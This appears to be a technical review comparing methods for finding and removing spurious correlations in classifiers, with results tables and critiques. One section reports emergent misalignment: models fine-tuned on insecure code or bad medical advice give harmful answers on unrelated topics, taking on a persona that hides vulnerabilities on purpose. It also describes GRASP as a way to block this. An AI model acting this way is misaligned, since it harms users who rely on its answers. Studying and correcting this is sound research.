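Debiasing lowers accuracy even without a shortcut. At 50%, SITAR reaches 68.8% accuracy on data like the training set, compared with 74.4% for ERM. Since guessing gives 50%, SITAR loses almost a quarter of ERM's gain over guessing. Pal and colleagues call this loss modest and expected, although their introduction says that performance does not degrade when the data contain no shortcut. JTT and LfF lose far more. Without a shortcut, many of the examples that JTT repeats are images with flipped labels.

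### Photographs without conflicting examples

For their pixel experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds, Pal and colleagues trained every method on data filtered so that the shortcut always matches the label. The test sets contain all four groups. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Method | CelebA: blond hair | CelebA: attractiveness | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2 / 27.5 | 54.4 / 15.3 | 56.8 / 23.9 |
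| JTT | 64.7 / 26.3 | 54.4 / 20.9 | 62.3 / 18.8 |
| LfF | 62.1 / 25.3 | 53.0 / 15.5 | 57.8 / 22.2 |
| Chroma-VAE | 82.0 / 54.4 | 66.9 / 53.1 | 70.5 / 11.2 |
| SITAR | 81.1 / 58.9 | 63.6 / 61.0 | 57.1 / 31.0 |

SITAR has the highest worst-group accuracy on all three tasks. Its lead over Chroma-VAE on CelebA is hard to judge because Pal and colleagues evidently copied Chroma-VAE's CelebA scores from Yang and colleagues instead of rerunning the method under their own conditions. The scores are identical to the ones Yang and colleagues published and have a spread of zero.

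Guessing by coin flip would give a worst-group accuracy of 50%, since it is right half the time in every group. SITAR and Chroma-VAE beat that by 3 to 11 percentage points on CelebA, but both fall well below it on Waterbirds.

Chroma-VAE scores 11.2% on Waterbirds, below ERM's 23.9%. Pal and colleagues take this as a sign that dividing the latent space fails when the shortcut is as complex as a whole landscape, a limitation that Yang and colleagues had anticipated. Chroma-VAE's average accuracy of 70.5% suggests a more specific explanation. A classifier that followed only the background would average 50% on this test set, and one that called every bird a landbird would average 78%, so Chroma-VAE looks more like the second. Its remaining latent dimensions may have held too little information about either bird or background, so the classifier relied on the majority class.

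These experiments test the whole method, including how the encoder divides the shortcut and core features among its dimensions. They don't test whether shortcuts correlate more strongly with labels than core features do, because filtering makes both correlations about 1.

### Standard training sets

Pal and colleagues also applied SITAR to the features of networks pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned the networks along with SITAR. For these experiments, they used the standard training sets, which include conflicting examples, and chose models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The scores for the other methods come from earlier papers.

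| Dataset | ERM | JTT | LfF | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: blond hair | 95.6 / 47.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 85.1 / 77.2 | 92.9 / 81.1 |
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 91.2 / 78.0 | 93.1 / 87.3 |
| BAR, average only | 60.5 | 68.5 | 62.9 | 71.7 |

SITAR can work even when the ordering assumption is false for the features themselves. It is false on the datasets tested, since gender has a label correlation of only 0.31 and the background 0.87. SITAR still improves greatly on ERM and roughly equals JTT in worst-group accuracy, with a better average on CelebA.

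Pal and colleagues conclude from the CelebA result that their score identifies gender in the pretrained features, but accuracy alone can't establish that. They don't report which dimensions scored highest or what accuracy equal noise would have given on these datasets.

Pal and colleagues used α = 0.1 here. At that noise level, and with CelebA's correlations of 1 and 0.31, the linear model would need a λ of about 420 to switch features. This is only a rough guide, because a network's raw class scores can be much larger than the linear model's outputs, which increases the penalty from the same noise. Still, the estimate raises the possibility that much of the gain comes from other parts of the procedure. The BAR result also supports this possibility, because SITAR gained 11 percentage points there even though its formula, taken literally, makes the scores depend on how the six classes are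 numbered.

Pal and colleagues also argue that the jump from 31.0% to 87.3% on Waterbirds confirms that the pixel encoder, not SITAR's objective, caused the low score. But the training set, network, image size and model selection also changed, and ERM rose from 23.9% to 72.6% under the same changes.

### Chroma-VAE on its own benchmarks

Chroma-VAE does best where a shortcut is compact and strong. On ColorMNIST, Yang and colleagues measured 72.4% accuracy under reversed colours, compared with 17.8% for an ordinary classifier and 63.8% for JTT. They also tested it on images that join a digit, 0 or 1, to a coat or a dress. The garment defines the label, and the digit matched that label in every training image. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0.6% to 73.8%.

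Results on medical images were more mixed. Yang and colleagues combined about 20,000 chest X-rays from two collections so that 90% of the images from one were negative for pneumonia and 90% of those from the other were positive. Chroma-VAE raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. The classifier no longer depended on the collection, but it retained little information for recognising pneumonia. Yang and colleagues blame the VAE, which models X-rays poorly and so loses useful detail.

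On Camelyon17, Pal and colleagues found that Chroma-VAE made matters worse:

| Method | Hospitals seen in training | Unseen hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.6% | 81.6% |
| JTT | 94.7% | 81.8% |
| LfF | 95.4% | 80.8% |
| Chroma-VAE | 82.6% | 74.5% |
| SITAR | 95.4% | 83.3% |

The benchmark's balanced sampling leaves hospital and label uncorrelated, so the information that best predicts the label is mostly about the tissue. Chroma-VAE collects that information in z₁ and then discards it. This seems a simpler explanation for its losses than the one Pal and colleagues give, that the staining differences are subtle. Because hospital and label are uncorrelated, SITAR's small gain over ERM can't confirm the ordering assumption either.

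### Why removing a real shortcut can lower accuracy

A drop in accuracy after debiasing doesn't prove that the method suppressed a core feature. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a truly spurious feature can also raise error, even when the core features completely determine the target and remain intact.

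Khani and Liang's simplest case has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and a target y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + a·z₂ for some number a, so it adds no information beyond the core features. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and they assume that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do.

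Without s, the smallest solution is a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With s, it is a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². The two models then predict

without s: 2z₁

with s: z₁ + s = 2z₁ + a·z₂

The true weight on z₂ is 2. If a is between 0 and 4, the model with s comes closer to that weight than the model without s, so removing s increases the error whenever z₂ varies in the test data. If a is negative or above 4, removing s helps.

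The same thing happens whenever there are more features than training examples, because some combinations of the core features never vary in training. A model gives those combinations no weight unless it includes the spurious feature, which gives them some weight indirectly. That weight helps if it has the right sign and is less than twice the best value.

Khani and Liang prove that the values of the target and the spurious feature in the training and test data don't determine whether removing the spurious feature helps, except when the two are proportional. For the same values, they can construct some core features for which removal lowers the error and others for which it raises it. Label correlation depends only on those values, so we can't tell from even a correct ranking how removing the spurious feature will affect accuracy.

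In one experiment, a network trained on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs predicted whether a person wears lipstick. One version also received an annotation for earrings, the spurious feature.

| Group | Share of data | With earrings annotation | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
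| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the annotation lowered average performance by one percentage point and raised performance in the smallest group by 26. In a comparable test with pairs of digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew. This fits the theory, since more examples leave fewer combinations unseen.

Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost accuracy with unlabelled data. They used the model with the annotation to label 50,000 more photographs, then added those labels to the training data for a model without the annotation. The second model averaged 83.2% accuracy and kept 58.7% in the earrings-only group. This method requires knowing which feature to withhold.

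Removing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. In a second regression example, two spurious features each have a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1. On CelebA, withholding hair colour from a model that used both hair colour and earrings lowered accuracy in the earrings-only group from 37.0% to 33.3%. A method that starts with the feature most correlated with the label could therefore suppress the strongest shortcut and strengthen a lower-ranked one.

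### Weak and rare shortcuts

A rare shortcut can gain even more influence when a method penalises a core feature by mistake. In the earlier linear example, the core feature has a label correlation of 0.7. If the second feature is instead a phrase that occurs in 1% of documents, always in the same class, its label correlation is only 0.10. Scaled to a variance of 1, as in a typical latent dimension, this feature is about 10 in documents that contain the phrase and −0.1 in the rest, so a small weight can decide the prediction for the documents that contain it.

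| | Without noise | α = 1, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the core feature | ±0.70 | ±0.11 |
| Contribution of the phrase where it occurs | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Without noise, the core feature outweighs the phrase, and the classifier is right on 85% of the documents that contain the phrase. With the penalty, the phrase always outweighs the core feature. If the phrase occurs only in the other class at test time, accuracy on the documents that contain it falls from 85% to 0%, while accuracy over all documents falls by less than one percentage point. The phrase begins to outweigh the core feature at α²(1 + λ) = 0.38, a tenth of the threshold for the two balanced features.

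Finding a rare shortcut doesn't guarantee that a trained network will stop relying on it. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes two attempts to correct networks trained for 70 epochs on data that included examples with a spurious pattern. One continued training for another 70 epochs without those examples, and the other used group influence to try to undo their effect. After either correction, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before on all three datasets. Training a new network without the examples would avoid the problem, but only if someone has found all of them.

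### Corrections that rely on faulty labels

Group annotations would make a correlation ranking unnecessary, but methods that infer those annotations can also make mistakes. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods under harsh conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with only eight in each of the smallest groups, and 200 validation images, with only two in each. They did not test SITAR or Chroma-VAE, but they directly measured what happens when a correction has the wrong target.

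Four of the methods need to know which images contain the shortcut:

- **Deep feature reweighting (DFR)** retrains the last layer on a subset with equal group sizes.
- **Group DRO** concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss.
- **P-ClArC** finds a direction in the latent space that represents the shortcut and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** penalises the classifier's sensitivity to such a direction, much as SITAR does for single dimensions.

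For the last two, Delzer and Bender compute the direction from images of one class only, because the shortcut and the core feature vary together across classes and the direction would mix them. Label correlation compares classes, so nothing prevents it from mixing the two features.

Delzer and Bender ran each of these methods with the true labels and again with labels inferred by SpRAy. SpRAy groups images by the heatmaps of a classifier's decisions, and a person then marks out the groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy on a version of Camelyon17 in which the hospital does correlate with the label. The uncorrected model scored 42.1%.

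| Method | True labels | Inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 60.5% | 57.5% |
| Group DRO | 75.6% | 38.6% |
| P-ClArC | 65.3% | 32.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 54.9% | 34.7% |

All four methods helped when given the true labels, but three did harm when given the inferred ones. In the two groups of healthy tissue, about 29% and 36% of the inferred labels were wrong. Faulty labels don't always make results worse. On a synthetic dataset of coloured squares, where the inferred labels were almost perfect, RR-ClArC's average across groups was 86.8% with the inferred labels and 79.6% with the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such fluctuations mainly to the tiny validation groups.

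SpRAy sometimes found a different pattern from the intended one. On one version of Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of a few of them. On CelebA, it grouped images by background colour instead of gender and produced no usable gender labels.

The most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), doesn't use group labels. It alters images until the classifier changes its prediction, and a teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine settings. The teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD used information that the biased training set lacks.

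The validation data offered little protection against choosing a harmful correction. The smallest group had two images, so measured accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on 35% of such images would still have a 12% chance of scoring 100%.

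## Extra information that separates spurious from core features

Inputs and labels alone can't show which feature is spurious, and group annotations are expensive and sometimes wrong. Some methods therefore use another source of information, such as a second dataset or a pretrained model's predictions. Others use the arrangement of examples in a network's feature space, or a judge's assessment of what a feature encodes.

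### Comparing two datasets

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, present GIC (group inference via data comparison). It needs a comparison set in which the groups occur in different proportions than in the training set. GIC trains a classifier to guess each example's spurious attribute, ŷₛ, without any annotations of that attribute. The classifier should maximise

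I(y; ŷₛ) + γ · KL(P_train(y|ŷₛ) ‖ P_comparison(y|ŷₛ))

The first term is the mutual information between the guess and the label in the training data. Like label correlation, it is high for any attribute that predicts the label, core or spurious. The second term measures how much the label's distribution, given the guess, differs between the two datasets. A core feature should add nothing to this term, because its relation to the label stays the same. The weight γ was 10 for the image datasets. In practice, Han and Zou minimise the cross-entropy between guess and label in place of the first term, because mutual information is hard to estimate.

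A feature is spurious because its correlation with the label is unstable, so a change in that correlation is better evidence than a high correlation. A comparison set acts as a second environment, and knowing the environments makes it possible to distinguish the two processes in Lin and colleagues' counterexample.

The second term can outweigh the first. Suppose the comparison set has the same class proportions as the training set, but the shortcut is unrelated to the label there. For a perfect reading of the shortcut, the second term equals the shortcut's mutual information with the label in training. The shortcut therefore scores (1 + γ) · I(shortcut; y), while the core feature scores I(core; y). With γ = 10, the background in Waterbirds scores 11 × 0.54 = 5.9 bits, compared with at most 0.78 for the bird. In CelebA, gender scores 0.92 and hair colour 0.61. GIC would pick the shortcut in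 both datasets, although the core feature is the better predictor.

If the comparison set has the same bias as the training set, the second term is zero and GIC selects the better predictor. Han and Zou acknowledge that GIC then infers groups the same way an ERM model does.

Han and Zou's CelebA experiment comes close to this case. They used the validation set for comparison, where 25.2% of the women and 2.2% of the men are blond, compared with 24.2% and 2.0% in training. Gender scores 0.09 and hair colour still scores 0.61, so the objective favours the core feature. GIC nevertheless worked well on CelebA, possibly because its classifier was a single layer on top of a network never trained on these faces, and gender may have been easier to read from that network's features than hair colour. Worst-group accuracy rose when they made the comparison set's group proportions differ more from the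 training set's.

The core feature's relation to the label can also appear to change. If digit shape matches the label 75% of the time in each class and the classes are balanced, a digit that looks like class 1 has a 75% chance of belonging to class 1. In a comparison set where 80% of the examples belong to class 1, that chance is 92%. GIC would count this as instability, so the two sets should have the same class proportions.

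When the comparison set has no labels, Han and Zou replace the label in the second term with the image's features. They prove that this gives a lower bound on the original term if images in the same group look alike in both datasets. Using a different camera for one dataset would violate that condition, and GIC might then respond to the camera.

### How well GIC finds the groups

GIC forms groups by combining each example's class with its inferred attribute. Han and Zou measured how well it finds the minority groups, such as waterbirds on land. Recall, the share of true minority examples that GIC finds, was above 60% on Waterbirds and above 80% on ColorMNIST, CelebA and CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group. Precision, the share of examples assigned to a minority group that belong there, was higher for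 GIC than for ERM or EIIL on almost all datasets.

High recall doesn't guarantee high precision when a group is tiny. CelebA's training set has more than 16 blond women for every blond man. If GIC found 80% of the men but mistook 5% of the women for men, only about half of the people it labeled blond men would be men. On CelebA, 91.7% of GIC's errors were women, typically with short hair, whom it classified as men.

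The table shows worst-group accuracy for a method that uses the inferred groups to guide how it mixes pairs of training examples. LISA uses the same mixing with true group annotations.

| Method | ColorMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.4% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| JTT | 67.3% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| EIIL | 65.5% | 77.2% | 81.7% | 67.0% |
| GIC | 72.2% | 86.3% | 89.4% | 72.5% |
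| GIC without early stopping | 65.1% | 80.1% | 86.9% | 67.6% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

GIC comes close to LISA on every dataset, but Han and Zou used validation data with group annotations to decide when to stop training the final model. Without that early stopping, accuracy falls by 2.5 to 7.1 percentage points. Their claim that GIC requires no additional information is therefore too strong, even if the comparison set is not counted. JTT and EIIL also used these annotations for tuning, so comparing GIC with them is fair.

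When no other data are available, Han and Zou also propose making a comparison set from the training data. They train an ERM model and sample equally from the examples it gets right and the examples it gets wrong. This method reached 72.2% on ColorMNIST, the same as with a real validation set. But the method adds no information, so Lin and colleagues' theorem still applies. In their counterexample, sampling by an ERM model's errors makes the stronger feature look unstable even when it is the core feature, which is also how EIIL fails.

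### Surprise relative to a pretrained model

A pretrained model already encodes which features are likely to occur together. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) uses this as the extra information. The method treats a correlation in the fine-tuning data as spurious if that correlation is unlikely under the pretrained model.

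The main example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Every training example demonstrates the task but also carries the persona of someone who hides vulnerabilities on purpose. Label correlation can't identify this persona as spurious, because a feature present in every example has no variance and its correlation with anything is undefined.

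The method examines how fine-tuning changes each weight matrix. It uses LoRA, which adds a trainable update ΔW of low rank to the matrix and leaves the original weights fixed. The update is roughly proportional to the sum of the gradients from all N training examples, and each gradient is modelled as a spurious part plus a task part. The theory rests on three assumptions:

1. **The spurious factor is coherent.** Its part of every gradient points in the same direction, u_S v_Sᵀ, and only the size αᵢ varies between examples.
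2. **The task is complex.** The average task gradient, μ, is spread about equally over r directions, so no single direction holds more than ‖μ‖/√r. The rest is independent noise with a typical size of at most τ.
3. **The spurious correlation is surprising.** The average size ᾱ of the spurious part is much larger than both ‖μ‖ and τ/√N.

The third assumption follows from how models learn. If a model assigns probability p to a persona, the gradient that pushes it towards that persona is proportional to 1 − p. The value of 1 − p is 0.99 for an unlikely persona (p = 0.01) and 0.05 for a likely one (p = 0.95).

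Under these assumptions, the strongest direction in ΔW is close to the spurious one. If u₁ and v₁ are the leading singular vectors of ΔW, which describe that strongest direction, then

|u₁ · u_S| · |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N))

A value of 1 means a perfect match. The proof bounds the update's strength along its leading direction from below and above. The strength is at least what the spurious direction alone supplies, minus what the task and the noise could cancel, and at most the spurious part's share along u₁ and v₁, plus what the task and the noise could add. Both bounds can hold only if the leading and spurious directions nearly coincide. With r = 16 and a spurious part five times as large as the task part, the match is at least 0.9, ignoring noise. If the spurious part is half as large as the task part, the guaranteed match falls to 0. More data reduces only the noise term.

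GRASP, a method from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, fine-tunes the model once, records the leading direction for each matrix and discards the fine-tuned model. It then fine-tunes again from the original model, subtracting from every gradient its component along that direction. This blocks only changes made during fine-tuning, so the model keeps whatever it had already encoded there.

### What the fine-tuning experiments found

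After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, a coding model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to 59.1% of general questions. The figure was 4.0% when Gilligan-Lee and colleagues excluded incoherent answers. After three epochs with GRASP, both figures were 0.0%. The model still performed the intended task of writing vulnerable code in 92.3% of cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. With a version that found the direction from labelled answers, 9.8% of all answers were misaligned after two epochs.

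On a smaller model trained to give bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5% without affecting the intended task. The third experiment used financial advice from Reddit, and 70% of the documents leaned right politically. Fine-tuning raised the share of right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%, but only to 39.7% with GRASP. The score for financial substance fell from 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning to 0.77 without GRASP and 0.99 with it, so all the fine-tuned versions were worse at the task.

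These results are good evidence that the leading direction carries much of the unwanted behaviour in these datasets. But in all three experiments, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose data that plausibly meet the assumptions. An experiment without a spurious factor would have been useful, because any update has a leading direction and GRASP blocks it regardless. They say their theorem guarantees nothing in such a case and advise users to inspect the direction and judge whether it is worth removing, so the method again relies on human judgment.

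If the pretrained model already associates nurses with women, fine-tuning on biographies in which every nurse is a woman produces only small gradients from that bias. The leading direction may then belong to the task, so GRASP would slow down learning and leave the bias in place. Even a correct direction wouldn't help much, because GRASP preserves what the model has already encoded along it. In the political experiment, GRASP could at best return the model to its pretrained 33.6%, along with any bias that figure reflects.

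A surprising feature can also be one the developer wants. If every answer in the fine-tuning data follows a strict new format, the format is coherent and surprising, but it may be the whole purpose of the training. The comparison with the pretrained model identifies what is new in the data, but the developer still has to decide what is unwanted.

### Distance from the class centre

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use the way examples are spread out in a trained network's feature space. If most waterbirds appear on water and the network relies heavily on backgrounds, the average waterbird lies in a region dominated by water. A waterbird on land then lies far from its own class's average and may be closer to the average landbird. Their method, NSF (neutralising spurious features), works in four steps:

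1. Compute the average feature vector of each class, and split each class into examples closest to their own average and examples closer to another class's average.
2. Average the two parts separately, then take the midpoint. If the parts differ only in the shortcut, it cancels out.
3. Learn a scale and an offset for each feature coordinate that move all examples of a class towards its midpoint.
4. Train a new classifier on the transformed features, sampling equally from both parts.

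NSF rests on what Li and colleagues call the "strong spurious assumption", that a model becomes biased only when the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature. In their model of the data, the core feature equals the label y, which is −1 or +1. The spurious feature is B · a, where a matches the label with probability ρ and B ≥ 1 is its strength. The first step separates the examples correctly if

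1 − (2ρ − 1)²B⁴ < 0

This is easier to interpret after rearranging. The shortcut's label correlation is 2ρ − 1, so the condition becomes

label correlation · B² > 1

The 1 on the right is the core feature's label correlation multiplied by its squared strength. NSF therefore doesn't require the shortcut to correlate more strongly with the label than the core feature does, and in this model the shortcut never does. A shortcut that matches 95% of labels needs a strength of 1.05, and one that matches 60% needs 2.24. Fazla and Hashemi's condition for learning a shortcut first also multiplies label correlation by feature strength.

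NSF thus replaces one ordering assumption with another. If the shortcut is too weak and the core feature matches every label, no example crosses to another class's side, and NSF leaves the classes alone. This failure is harmless, but it depends on clean labels. In MCOLOR, colour is the core feature and matches 85% of labels, while shape matches 75%. Unless shape is clearly the stronger feature in the network, the examples that cross over are those whose colour conflicts with the label, so NSF would neutralise colour. Li and colleagues criticise methods that treat simple features as spurious for failing when the task changes from digits to colours, but their own method can fail in the same way when labels are noisy.

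One experiment on CelebA swapped the roles, making gender the target and hair colour the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose slightly, from 90.6% with ordinary training to 92.4% with NSF, while average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.8%. NSF evidently didn't suppress gender, but ordinary training had left little bias to correct.

### Results of NSF

The table gives worst-group accuracy. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays with no specified shortcut, and group DRO uses group annotations.

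| Dataset | ERM | JTT | NSF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 84.3% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | 68.1% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 69.3% | 79.5% | 69.9% |
| CheXpert | 31.2% | 60.4% | 70.2% | 74.5% |

NSF does better than JTT on every dataset and needs no group annotations, even to choose when to stop. To test whether the split matters, Li and colleagues replaced the two parts with randomly chosen examples on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy after the transformation was then only 74.0%.

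The validation set, which Li and colleagues used to learn the transformation, may still have supplied some outside information. According to Han and Zou, landbirds on water make up a much larger share of the Waterbirds validation set than of the training set. NSF would then have had more conflicting examples than the training set provides.

Li and colleagues report that the CelebA heatmaps highlight the hair for the original model and the face for the corrected one, and they count hair colour as the bias that NSF found. They don't specify which task the heatmaps show. If the target was gender, this is a success, but if it was hair colour, as in their main experiment, NSF moved the classifier away from the core feature.

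NSF may not work for weaker biases, according to its paper. It also adjusts each coordinate separately, so it can't cleanly remove a shortcut that shares coordinates with the core feature.

### Asking a judge what a feature encodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits* and tested it on a classifier that told professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so profession and gender both had a label correlation of 1, and no ranking by correlation could separate them.

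SHIFT starts with a classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. Sparse autoencoders divide these activations into features, and SHIFT estimates how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero. A person then examines the most influential features and deletes those that seem irrelevant to the task. The table shows accuracy on balanced data. The gender column measures how well the classifier's output predicts gender, so 50% is ideal.

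| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Features chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The person's choices gave higher worst-group accuracy than an automatic choice based on balanced, labelled data. This is only one task, but it shows that human judgement can be very informative. The person also didn't need to suspect gender in advance, because they could see it in the features.

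The judge contributes knowledge of the task. Suppose the same biographies were used to train a classifier for gender. The judge would now keep the gender features and delete the ones about nursing. No statistic computed from the data could produce that switch, because the texts, the labels and every correlation would be identical. Marks and colleagues likewise argue that such signals are a problem because nobody intended them, however well they predict.

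A judge can only choose among the features an autoencoder provides. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeats the biography test with features chosen using labels, and an autoencoder specialised for the subject area raised worst-group accuracy to 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for a general one. Autoencoders also miss part of the activations, between 1% and 15% of the variance in Marks and colleagues' models, and a judge would not see a shortcut encoded there.

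### Replacing the human judge

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, gave the judge's role to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They first ranked the features by their influence on the biased classifier:

influence = (d · P) · (mean activation in class 1 − mean activation in class 0)

Here d is the direction that the feature adds to the activations, and P contains the classifier's weights. With balanced classes, the difference between the means is the feature's correlation with the label multiplied by twice its standard deviation. This ranking is therefore closely related to label correlation and puts both gender and profession features at the top. To separate them, the language model rated how closely each feature was related to each concept, based on the five texts that activated the feature most and the five words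 the feature promoted most.

The model agreed moderately with human ratings and tended to overlook real connections. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, after the researchers adjusted the instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.44 would mean the model and the person agreed on 72% of the features.

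Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version without a language model judge, which ranks features by their influence on a second classifier trained to predict gender. *SAEBench* uses this version. It avoids the cost and possible biases of a language model, but someone has to identify the shortcut first.

Both versions serve mainly to evaluate autoencoders. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that deleting the features restores:

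score = (accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − original accuracy)

SHIFT's result on the biographies would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81 across autoencoders. The two versions therefore rank autoencoders similarly, though they may choose different features.

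Researchers still use the version with gender labels. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, used the test to compare two ways of training autoencoders, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) deleted 2 to 100 features in this way. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that the score also depends on how the classifiers are trained, including the batch size and weight penalty. A low score can therefore come from those settings as well as from an autoencoder that mixes gender with profession.
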